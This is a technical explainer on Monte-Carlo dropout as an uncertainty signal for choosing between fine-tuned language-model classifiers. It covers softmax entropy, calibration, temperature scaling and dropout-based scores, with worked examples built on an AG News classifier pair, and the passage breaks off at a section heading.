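# Monte-Carlo dropout as a signal for choosing between fine-tuned language models

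## The problem of choosing between fine-tuned models, and the terms it needs

Monte-Carlo (MC) dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about an input. The user runs the trained network several times on the same input, disabling a different random part of the network each time, and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. One proposed use of this estimate is to choose between models when no one knows which is competent, by picking the one whose averaged prediction is least uncertain.

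Developers might fine-tune the same language model into two news classifiers, one that sorts articles into World and Sports and another that sorts them into Business and Science/Technology. Given an unlabelled report of a sports match, both classifiers will return an answer, because each returns one for any text. The system then needs a way to choose which answer to keep.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *From Mimicking to Integrating*, built this pair from AG News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles on the four topics. (A first version appeared in December 2021 as *Model Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Amalgamation for Pre-Trained Language Models*.) They wanted to train one new model covering all four topics, and assumed that privacy rules prevented them from using the original labelled data. On test articles from all four topics, the two classifiers alone were correct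 49.9% and 47.5% of the time, since each must fail on articles outside its own topics. A model trained on the full labelled data reached 94.6%. A rule that picked the right classifier for each article could close most of that gap.

The candidate models are the models the rule chooses among, and a candidate's label set is the set of classes it can output. For a given input, the right model is the candidate whose label set contains the true label, and any other candidate is a wrong model. Li and colleagues assumed that label sets do not overlap and that every input has a right model among the candidates. Together these assumptions make the problem simple enough to study, though neither always holds.

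### From pre-training to class probabilities

Both classifiers come from the same pre-training, in which developers train a network on a large body of unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained the language model of that name on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. For much of the training, they hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusted the network until it could fill them in. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues the training on labelled examples of one task. It changes all the weights and adds only a final classification layer, with one row of weights per label. Pre-training took four days on a cluster of specialised processors, while fine-tuning for any of the paper's tasks took at most an hour on one such processor. Because fine-tuning takes so little computation, people produce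 many fine-tuned versions of one model, each for its own task.

For each article, the classification layer computes one number per label, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two labels, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of 5 and 0 give 0.993 and 0.007.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the candidate's own label set, so there is no share left for "none of these". Given the match report, the Business and Science/Technology classifier has to divide the whole 100% between Business and Science/Technology. Li and colleagues put this as an identity. If Y is a candidate's label set and x the input, the candidate estimates

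P(y | x, y ∈ Y) = P(y | x) / P(y ∈ Y | x)

The denominator on the right is the probability that the article belongs to the candidate's topics at all. A selection rule requires this probability, but softmax does not provide it. Uncertainty serves as a proxy, in the hope that a model will be less certain about inputs of a kind it never saw in training.

The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

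H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log |Y|, when all |Y| labels are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two labels is 0.69. The prediction of 0.88 and 0.12 has an entropy of 0.37, and the prediction of 0.993 and 0.007 has an entropy of 0.04. Single-pass entropy is the entropy of the probabilities from one ordinary run of the model.

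The maximum possible entropy, log |Y|, depends on the number of labels, which matters when candidates have label sets of different sizes. Suppose a two-label model is split 50–50, for an entropy of 0.69, while a four-label model puts 0.7 on one label and 0.1 on each of the others, for an entropy of 0.94. A rule that picks the lower entropy would choose the two-label model, even though it favors neither label. Li and colleagues therefore divide each entropy by log |Y|, which gives 1.00 for the two-label model and 0.68 for the four-label one, so the rule chooses the four-label model instead.

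### Dropout as a training method

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) randomly omitted each hidden unit (a value the network computes between input and output) with probability 0.5 for each training example. Because any unit may be missing, training discourages units that are useful only in combination with particular others.

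Dropout can also be seen as training 2^N smaller networks that share their weights, where N is the number of hidden units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, call these "thinned" networks. Averaging the predictions of many thinned networks works well but requires one run per network. Hinton and colleagues instead switched dropout off after training and ran the complete network once, with the weights leaving each hidden unit halved because twice as many units were now active. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, this single run gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^N thinned networks. For deeper networks it is an approximation, though in their tests it performed about as well as averaging over many thinned networks.

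Dropout is normally off when a model is in use because a single run without it takes little compute and is accurate and repeatable. But a single run doesn't show whether the thinned networks disagree, so MC dropout turns the random omissions back on to measure this. The news classifiers don't need to be changed, because Devlin and colleagues applied dropout with probability 0.1 to all layers of BERT in pre-training and kept that probability in fine-tuning.

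### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence in an answer usually means the largest of its softmax probabilities. The model is calibrated if confidence agrees with the share of correct answers: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M of equal width by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

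ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 48 of them are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 26 are correct. The gaps between average confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. In tests on images, Guo and colleagues found that a small, older type of network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. ECE increased with both network depth and width.

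A model can have low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives the limiting case of a model that attaches its overall success rate to every answer. If the model is correct 80% of the time and always reports 0.8, its ECE is zero, but its correct and wrong answers all have the same score.

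Calibration is also normally measured on inputs like those in the training data. Inputs from some other source are out-of-distribution, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but keeps its label, as when a classifier trained on handwritten characters is given typed ones. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never had, so the model cannot label it correctly. For the World and Sports classifier, a match report copied from a fan's blog is at most a covariate shift, while a quarterly earnings report is a semantic shift. Choosing between the two news classifiers always involves semantic shift, because every article belongs to a class that one of them lacks.

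### Three tasks for one score

Researchers use uncertainty scores for error detection, out-of-distribution detection and model choice. In error detection, the score ranks one model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Out-of-distribution detection also involves one model, but the score has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated these as two related problems and used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score for both. In tests that closely resemble the news example, they trained topic classifiers with certain subjects left out, then checked whether confidence was lower on mistakes and on the missing subjects. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct (or familiar) case gets a higher confidence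 than a randomly drawn mistaken (or foreign) one; guessing gives 50%. With 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects left out, the AUROC was 89% for mistakes and 75% for foreign subjects. With 2 of 8 Reuters news subjects left out, it was 89% for mistakes and 92% for foreign subjects. So even with the same score and the same kind of model, performance on one task was a poor predictor of performance on the other.

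Later work on image classifiers suggests the gap is wider. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular methods for improving calibration or out-of-distribution detection made error detection worse. They argue that calibration methods often just bring average confidence down to average accuracy, while out-of-distribution methods lower the model's confidence in familiar inputs that it classifies correctly. Both effects bring the confidence of correct and mistaken answers closer together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give a small example in which training the same network with CutMix, a method that pastes pieces of images together, made it better at spotting out-of-distribution images but worse at ranking its own errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects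 that out-of-distribution detection, as researchers usually set it up, departs from its stated purpose of catching a classifier's failures.

Model choice differs from both in a more basic way. Error detection and out-of-distribution detection hold the model fixed and compare inputs. Model choice holds the input fixed and compares models. AUROC depends only on the order of one model's scores, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, but halving the scores of one candidate and not the other can change which candidate wins. An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose the classifiers produce these entropies:

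| Article | World/Sports classifier | Business/Science classifier | Classifier with lower entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World or Sports | 0.40 | 0.15 | Business/Science (wrong) |
| Business or Science | 0.60 | 0.03 | Business/Science (right) |

Each classifier is less certain about every article on the other's topics than about any article on its own, so each would score 100% AUROC at out-of-distribution detection. But the rule "choose the lower entropy" picks the Business and Science/Technology classifier for every article. The rule's selection accuracy, the share of inputs for which it picks the right model, is 50% on an even mix of topics. Dividing each entropy by log |Y| doesn't change the choice, because both label sets have two members.

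Model choice is the easier task in one respect, because it needs no threshold. A wrong model can be fairly confident without affecting the choice, as long as the right model is more confident. But the right model can still give a wrong answer. For example, the World and Sports classifier can assign the wrong one of its two labels to a report on Olympic diplomacy.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that confidence becomes comparable across models once each has been calibrated on a validation set. This requires labelled data, and for the news pair it would not cover every case. Each classifier's validation set covers only its own topics, but in every comparison one of the two models is classifying an article outside its topics, where its accuracy is zero whatever its confidence.

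### What the evidence has to settle

The case for choosing models by MC dropout depends on three questions.

1. Does the score measure ignorance? The entropy of the averaged prediction should be high because the model had no training on this kind of input. It can also be high because the article is ambiguous, as with a story about a technology company's profits, which might make the right model hesitate. And it can be low on a foreign input. In their critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the image happens to contain features that tell cats from dogs. They argue that Bayesian methods and ensembles, which try to represent what a model has not learned, do not cure this.

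2. Does it beat single-pass entropy? Li and colleagues, who built the news pair, ran each candidate 16 times per input. With two candidates that makes 32 runs per article instead of 2, an expense that only a better selection accuracy can justify.

3. Do scores from different models mean the same thing? Some systems already take this for granted. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of methods for sending each query to one of several models, describes a method that samples several responses from a strong and a weak model, groups them by meaning and compares the two entropies to decide which model should win. Yet the creators of the news pair warn that deeper models tend to make more confident predictions, so that a choice based on uncertainty will lean towards the stronger candidate when another is particularly weak, and they suggest calibrating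 the candidates according to size before comparing them.

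## Why the entropy of a single prediction can point to the wrong model

A wrong model can have the lowest entropy for two reasons. Its label set leaves out the true class, so even a flawless model can be nearly certain, and its training may have made it more confident than its accuracy warrants. Li and colleagues, who built the news pair, blame overconfidence when single-pass entropy misleads, although the missing class also appears as a cause in their derivation. Calibration can correct the overconfidence but not the missing class.

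### The probability that softmax leaves out

The previous section gave the identity behind a candidate's output. For a perfect candidate i with label set Yᵢ, and with T for the true probabilities over the labels of all candidates together, it reads

Tᵢ(y | x) = T(y | x, y ∈ Yᵢ) = T(y | x) / T(y ∈ Yᵢ | x)

The denominator, the sum of T(y | x) over the labels in Yᵢ, is the same for each of those labels, so it cancels in the ratio of any two labels' probabilities. The candidate's output therefore determines only the relative sizes of the numerators. Suppose the true probabilities of a candidate's two labels are 0.6 and 0.3 for one article and 0.002 and 0.001 for another. A perfect candidate outputs 0.67 and 0.33 for both, even though the first article has a 90% chance of belonging to one of the candidate's topics and the second has a 0.3% chance.

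Softmax also removes any shift shared by all the logits. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Even if a network's logits were all much lower on foreign articles, a drop of the same size in every logit would not affect the probabilities.

Suppose a match report has true probabilities of 0.99 for Sports, 0.0099 for Business, 0.0001 for Science/Technology and zero for World. For the Business and Science/Technology classifier, the denominator is 0.01, so a perfect version outputs 0.99 for Business and 0.01 for Science/Technology. The entropy of this output is 0.056, and the maximum is 0.69. The output is correct, because if the article did belong to one of the two topics, it would be Business 99 times in 100. A classifier can therefore have low entropy on a foreign input without being miscalibrated.

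The rule still picks the right model in this case, since a perfect World and Sports classifier gives Sports a probability of 1 and has an entropy of zero. It picks the wrong one when the article is ambiguous between the right model's labels. Suppose the article is about Olympic diplomacy, and the true probabilities are 0.89 for Sports and 0.10 for World, with Business and Science/Technology unchanged. The perfect World and Sports classifier now outputs 0.90 and 0.10, for an entropy of 0.33, while the other classifier's entropy is still 0.056. The rule therefore picks the Business and Science/Technology classifier, even though there is a 99% chance that the article belongs to World or Sports.

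Real classifiers are not perfect in this sense, but they can be just as sure of a foreign input, like the classifier of cats and dogs that labels an airplane. A classifier could confidently label a match report as Business if it is full of transfer fees and contract terms. In their critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input is foreign. They show that a model can be unsure how to label a familiar input and sure how to label a foreign one. Image classifiers were more uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, and so had several defensible labels, than about other familiar photographs. Uncertainty scores separated these multi-object photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the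 scores on average also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones. That average includes scores that use the raw logits, so keeping the information that softmax discards did not solve the problem.

Their test on text used BART, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. At the same threshold, uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and more than 92% of those from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. Guessing would accept 95%. SNLI has the same three labels, so BART's confidence may well have been justified, and the result counts less against the scores. QNLI is a different task and a closer parallel to choosing between models.

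Normalising a large language model's answers to multiple-choice questions also discards a denominator, though a different one. The model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, keep only the probabilities of the tokens for the permitted answers, such as "a" to "d", and divide each by their sum. This sum is at least available, but it is the probability that the reply will be one of the permitted letters. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions pushes it towards 1 whatever the subject of the question, so it probably carries little information about whether the question lies in the model's field.

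### How training raises confidence

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, if the correct label's logit is ahead by d, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a lead of 5 gives 0.0067 and a lead of 10 gives 0.000045. The loss keeps falling even though the predicted label stays the same. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss on every example, so no finite set of logits minimises the loss. Training ends because the developers stop it or because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, offsets the gain.

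Guo and colleagues saw the effect while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. When they reduced the size of the training steps partway through, the error rate and cross-entropy on test images both dropped immediately. The cross-entropy then rose again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse even as it classified more images correctly. Stronger weight decay improved calibration, even beyond the amount that was best for accuracy. Guo and colleagues report that network size and weak regularisation are associated with miscalibration, but don't claim that either causes it.

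Language models fine-tuned on little data show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for LLaMA-13b and left its original weights fixed. Without fine-tuning, and with three solved examples in the prompt, the model was well calibrated on commonsense questions but often wrong. With an adapter it was more accurate, and very confident in the answers it still got wrong. On science and mathematics questions, with only 411 training examples, even the average of five adapters had a cross-entropy of 4.04 on held-out questions. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% would have scored 1.39. The five adapters were right 41% of the time, well above chance, so the high cross-entropy must come from extreme confidence in wrong answers. On commonsense questions, with 8,741 training examples, the average of five adapters was right 83%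 of the time and had a cross-entropy of 0.58. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

All these measurements use test examples much like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 on inputs nothing like that data. The hidden units of such a network output the larger of their input and zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where the logit of class k is α(Vₖ·x) + aₖ. Provided no two rows of V are identical, for almost every x the largest logit's lead over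 the others grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.1α, the larger probability is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. It doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, although Hein and colleagues did find noise images that networks classified with high confidence. It doesn't cover BERT either, since BERT's attention layers are not piecewise affine and its inputs are sequences of bounded length from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for the news classifiers, but it does show that correct training on familiar data doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall as inputs become stranger. Softmax alone doesn't cause this high confidence, because Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend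 on the distance to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

### How well calibrated fine-tuned language models are

Li and colleagues cite *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* by Desai and Durrett (2020), among others, for the claim that pre-trained language models are overconfident. That paper's findings are milder than the citation suggests. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, a variant with more extensive pre-training, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The expected calibration error was between 0.018 and 0.027 on test examples from the same source as the training data, and between 0.036 and 0.126 on examples of the same task from another source.

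The worst case was BERT on HellaSWAG, a set of sentence continuations designed to be hard for pre-trained models. Its accuracy fell from 79% on familiar examples to 34%, and its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.126. A much smaller model without comparable pre-training (382,000 parameters to BERT's 110 million) had an even higher ECE of 0.404 on the same examples. Pre-training seems to have helped, and the larger models were not worse calibrated, contrary to what the image results of Guo and colleagues might suggest.

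Every shift that Desai and Durrett tested left the correct label among the model's options. When a two-topic news classifier receives an article outside its topics, no available label is correct, so its accuracy is zero. Its confidence is still at least 0.5, because its two probabilities must sum to one. Desai and Durrett's results therefore neither establish nor rule out the kind of overconfidence that matters for choosing a model. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured entropy on foreign topics and found that the values for right and wrong classifiers overlapped heavily.

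Recent language models are often worse calibrated after fine-tuning than Desai and Durrett's results suggest. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Presenting the questions in the chat format raised ECE by another 0.027.

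Instruction tuning harmed calibration much more in some models than in others. Without the chat format, it raised the ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.057 to 0.080, and that of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.062 to 0.384. The small Gemma model was right on 57% of the questions, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right on 82% with an ECE of 0.113. A rule that compared their entropies and chose the more confident model would probably pick Gemma too often. Instruction tuning is much broader than training a topic classifier, though, so these figures are better evidence that the effect is uneven than of how large it would be for the news pair.

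Fine-tuning can make confidence scores more or less useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores on six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics. It measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, rather than ECE. Of the 216 combinations, 112 became worse after fine-tuning (43 of them by a statistically significant amount) and 104 became better (47 significantly). Scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, and they depended on similarity to the training data as well as on output quality. Part of the change reflects the starting point, because a model that has not yet learned the task may not produce an answer at all. Between the first and last passes through the training data, 110 combinations became worse, but only two did so significantly.

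The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that modern networks are still substantially miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. It also describes work in which larger models gave more accurate confidence estimates. A candidate model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much its entropy needs correcting.

### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling is the most common correction. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature τ, before the softmax:

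pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and one below 1 drives them apart, but the order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose τ by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled examples held out of training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a classifier's prediction. Their formula for the best temperature implies that, at that temperature, the model's average entropy on the held-out examples equals its average cross-entropy on them. An overconfident model's average entropy is lower than its average cross-entropy, and scaling removes the difference.

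On familiar data this single number does a great deal. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. On text the gains were smaller: a classifier for 20 newsgroup subjects went from 0.080 to 0.041, and one for Reuters news, already well calibrated, did not improve. Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature for BERT on examples from the training source and then tested it on both sources:

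| Trained on → other source | Same source, before | Same source, after | Other source, before | Other source, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI → MNLI (entailment) | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB (paraphrase) | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG (continuation) | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.126 | 0.128 |

The last row shows that a temperature fitted on familiar continuations did not correct BERT's overconfidence on HellaSWAG. The best temperature was 0.99 on the familiar continuations and 3.61 on HellaSWAG.

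Desai and Durrett had more success on unfamiliar examples with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct label from a probability of 1 to, say, 0.9. With two labels and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the correct logit leads by 2.2, so training no longer pushes the logits ever further apart. Label smoothing cut BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.057 but raised it on familiar examples from 0.025 to 0.100.

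For a classifier with two labels, entropy depends only on the size of the gap between the logits, and a larger gap means lower entropy. Dividing every gap by the same τ leaves the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC for error detection or out-of-distribution detection stays exactly the same. (With three or more labels the order can change. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a lower entropy than 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but at a temperature of 3 the first set becomes roughly 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 and has the higher entropy, while the second set does not move.)

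The choice between two models can change all the same, because each has its own temperature. In the invented example of the previous section, the Business and Science/Technology classifier had the lower entropy on every article and the rule was right half the time. Dividing that classifier's logits by 3, and leaving the other classifier alone, gives these entropies:

| Article | World/Sports classifier | Business/Science classifier, τ = 3 | Classifier with lower entropy |
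| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World or Sports | 0.40 | 0.56 | World/Sports (right) |
| Business or Science | 0.60 | 0.41 | Business/Science (right) |

Selection accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, although neither classifier has become better at telling familiar articles from unfamiliar ones. Any temperature between about 1.8 and 5.9 would have the same effect, but the fitted temperature is not guaranteed to fall in that range. It depends on the classifier's mistakes on Business and Science/Technology articles, which are weak evidence of how it will behave on a match report.

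Temperature scaling can also fail for very accurate classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the held-out set contains no errors, the cross-entropy keeps falling as τ approaches zero, and scaling makes the model fully certain of every prediction. In the real news pair, one classifier's two topics made up half of the test articles, and it was right on 49.9% of all articles, so it misclassified about one in 500 articles on its own topics. A held-out set of 200 such articles would probably contain no errors. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which prevents the false certainty but leaves the classifier uncorrected. Anyone combining the models without labelled data would also have to rely on the original developers to fit the temperature and publish it with the weights.

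Temperature scaling has no effect on the perfect Business and Science/Technology classifier because it is already calibrated on its own topics. With enough held-out data, its best temperature is 1, so it still gives the Olympic report probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Changing which model is chosen would require an estimate of T(y ∈ Yᵢ | x), but a held-out set drawn only from Yᵢ contains no article for which that probability is low.

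## How dropout at inference yields an uncertainty score

MC dropout randomly perturbs the network and measures how its output for a particular article changes, so it needs no labelled data. Temperature scaling, by contrast, applies the same correction to every article. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) introduced MC dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* as approximate Bayesian inference, but anyone can run the procedure on a trained network with dropout layers without accepting that interpretation.

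### The procedure

For one input and one candidate model, the steps are:

1. Load the trained model in its normal inference mode, then switch on the dropout layers and nothing else. Other layers that behave differently in training, such as batch normalisation, stay in inference mode. The weights don't change.
2. Draw a random mask for each dropout layer. The mask sets each unit to zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and multiplies the remaining units by 1/(1 − r) so that the expected total stays the same. At r = 0.1, about one unit in ten disappears and the others grow by 11%.
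3. Run the input through the masked network and record the softmax probabilities. This is one stochastic pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh masks until there are K passes.
5. Average the K probabilities of each label.
6. Compute an uncertainty score from the average, or from the average and the separate passes together.

To choose between models, the user repeats this for every candidate and picks the one with the lowest score. Li and colleagues used K = 16 and r = 0.1. In their formulas, the averaged probabilities are used only to select a model, and the answer is that model's ordinary prediction.

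BERT and similar models can apply dropout masks in many places. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, list dropout layers after the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors), in each attention head and before the final classification layer. ELECTRA-base, a successor to BERT, has 37 dropout layers in its body, according to Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) switches on both kinds of dropout in BERT, hidden dropout and attention dropout. The dropout rate at inference can also differ from the rate used in training. *UAT-LITE* (2026), a recent method for pre-trained models, uses rates of 0.1 on the embeddings, 0.2 in the attention layers and 0.3 in the feed-forward layers.

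### Four scores from the same passes

Write pₜ(y) for the probability of label y in pass t, and p̄(y) for its average over the K passes. Four scores are in common use:

- Dropout entropy: H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged probabilities
- Mutual information, or BALD: H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₜ H(pₜ)
- Probability variance: (1/|Y|) Σ_y (1/K) Σₜ (pₜ(y) − p̄(y))²
- Sampled maximum probability: 1 − max_y p̄(y)

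Dropout entropy and sampled maximum probability measure total uncertainty. Both depend only on the average of the passes' predicted probabilities, so they indicate high uncertainty whether each pass spreads probability across several labels or different passes assign high probability to different labels. Mutual information and probability variance measure disagreement between passes, which researchers usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate passes from the dropout entropy. Researchers usually interpret that average as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data.

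If four dropout passes all give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, dropout entropy and sampled maximum probability are at their maximum, while mutual information (BALD) and probability variance are zero. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe sampled maximum probability and probability variance as measures of epistemic uncertainty and BALD as a measure of total uncertainty, but they appear to have swapped the labels for sampled maximum probability and BALD in that sentence. Their formulas are standard, so the slip affects only the interpretation.

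BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) was originally used to choose which examples people should label next. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between each pass's prediction and the averaged prediction. They doubt that it should be called epistemic uncertainty. If a two-label model's passes give one label probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, that would seem to represent complete ignorance, yet the mutual information is only 0.19 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) out of a possible 0.69. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats BALD as an estimate of how far the model's entropy would fall if it were trained on unlimited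 new data. In the setups the paper studied, the entropy of the averaged prediction was a better estimate of that fall, but BALD was still better for choosing examples to label.

Mutual information and probability variance are closely related. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that for a model trained on many examples, mutual information is approximately

½ Σ_y σ²(y) / p̄(y)

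where σ²(y) is the variance of label y's probability. Because of the division by p̄(y), a small wobble counts for more when the prediction is nearly certain. A variance of 0.0001 adds about 0.0002 nats around a probability of 0.5, but about 0.0026 around 0.98.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) favors mutual information over variance, arguing that variance is high when the mean probability p̄ is near 0.5, whether or not the passes agree. This is true of the label's variance, p̄(1 − p̄), but the variance between passes is zero whenever they agree.

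Shelmanov and colleagues describe their probability variance as averaged over classes, but their formula leaves out the factor 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of classes. The factor doesn't change how one model's answers rank, but it matters when choosing between models. With it, a 20-class model whose probability shifts between two classes across dropout passes gets a tenth of the score of a two-class model with the same shifts, so the version without it is fairer for comparing models with different numbers of classes.

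The name "dropout entropy" is also ambiguous. In its experiments, *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) uses it for the entropy of the vote shares, where each pass counts as one vote for its most probable label. With two labels, four passes that all give 0.51 to the same label have a vote entropy of zero, but the entropy of their averaged probabilities is nearly at its maximum. Here, dropout entropy always means the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

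### A worked example

Suppose model A is the World and Sports classifier, model B is the Business and Science/Technology classifier, and the input is a match report. The numbers below are invented. The first two rows give the probability of each model's top label, and entropies are divided by log 2.

| | Model A (right) | Model B (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout off | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Four stochastic passes | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.60, 0.95, 0.30 |
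| Average of the passes | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Single-pass entropy | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Dropout entropy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Probability variance | 0.00005 | 0.079 |
| Sampled maximum probability | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Single-pass entropy is lower for B, so selecting on it gives the wrong model, while selecting on any of the four dropout scores gives A. B's mutual information is its dropout entropy (0.602 nats) minus the average entropy of its individual passes (0.385 nats), so more than half of its total uncertainty comes from uncertainty within individual passes.

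With two labels per model, dropout entropy and sampled maximum probability always pick the same model, because both depend only on how far the average probability is from 0.5. Dropout entropy and mutual information can pick different models. Suppose the article is about Olympic diplomacy, A's passes give one of its labels probabilities of 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90, and B's give one of its labels 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 and 0.97. Dropout entropy is 0.33 nats for A and 0.20 for B, so the rule based on it picks B. Mutual information is 0.0003 for A and 0.03 for B, so a rule based on it picks A. A's passes are all similarly uncertain because the article is ambiguous between A's two labels, and mutual information subtracts that ambiguity.

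But mutual information has the opposite weakness. If B gave each of its two labels a probability of 0.5 in every pass, its mutual information would be zero, and the rule would choose B over a model that is 98% sure. Dropout entropy would reject B. Li and colleagues use dropout entropy, which seems the safer choice if wrong models often give probabilities near 0.5 and articles are seldom ambiguous.

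The probabilities must be averaged after the softmax, rather than the logits before it. B's four probabilities correspond to gaps of 4.6, 0.4, 2.9 and −0.8 between the two logits. The mean gap is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86 and a normalised entropy of 0.60 instead of 0.87. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the choice between averaging logits and averaging probabilities affects confidence and calibration, and *UAT-LITE* does combine logits. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a network with one hidden layer, an ordinary run already gives that mean, so more passes would only reproduce the single-pass prediction.

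### What makes the score move

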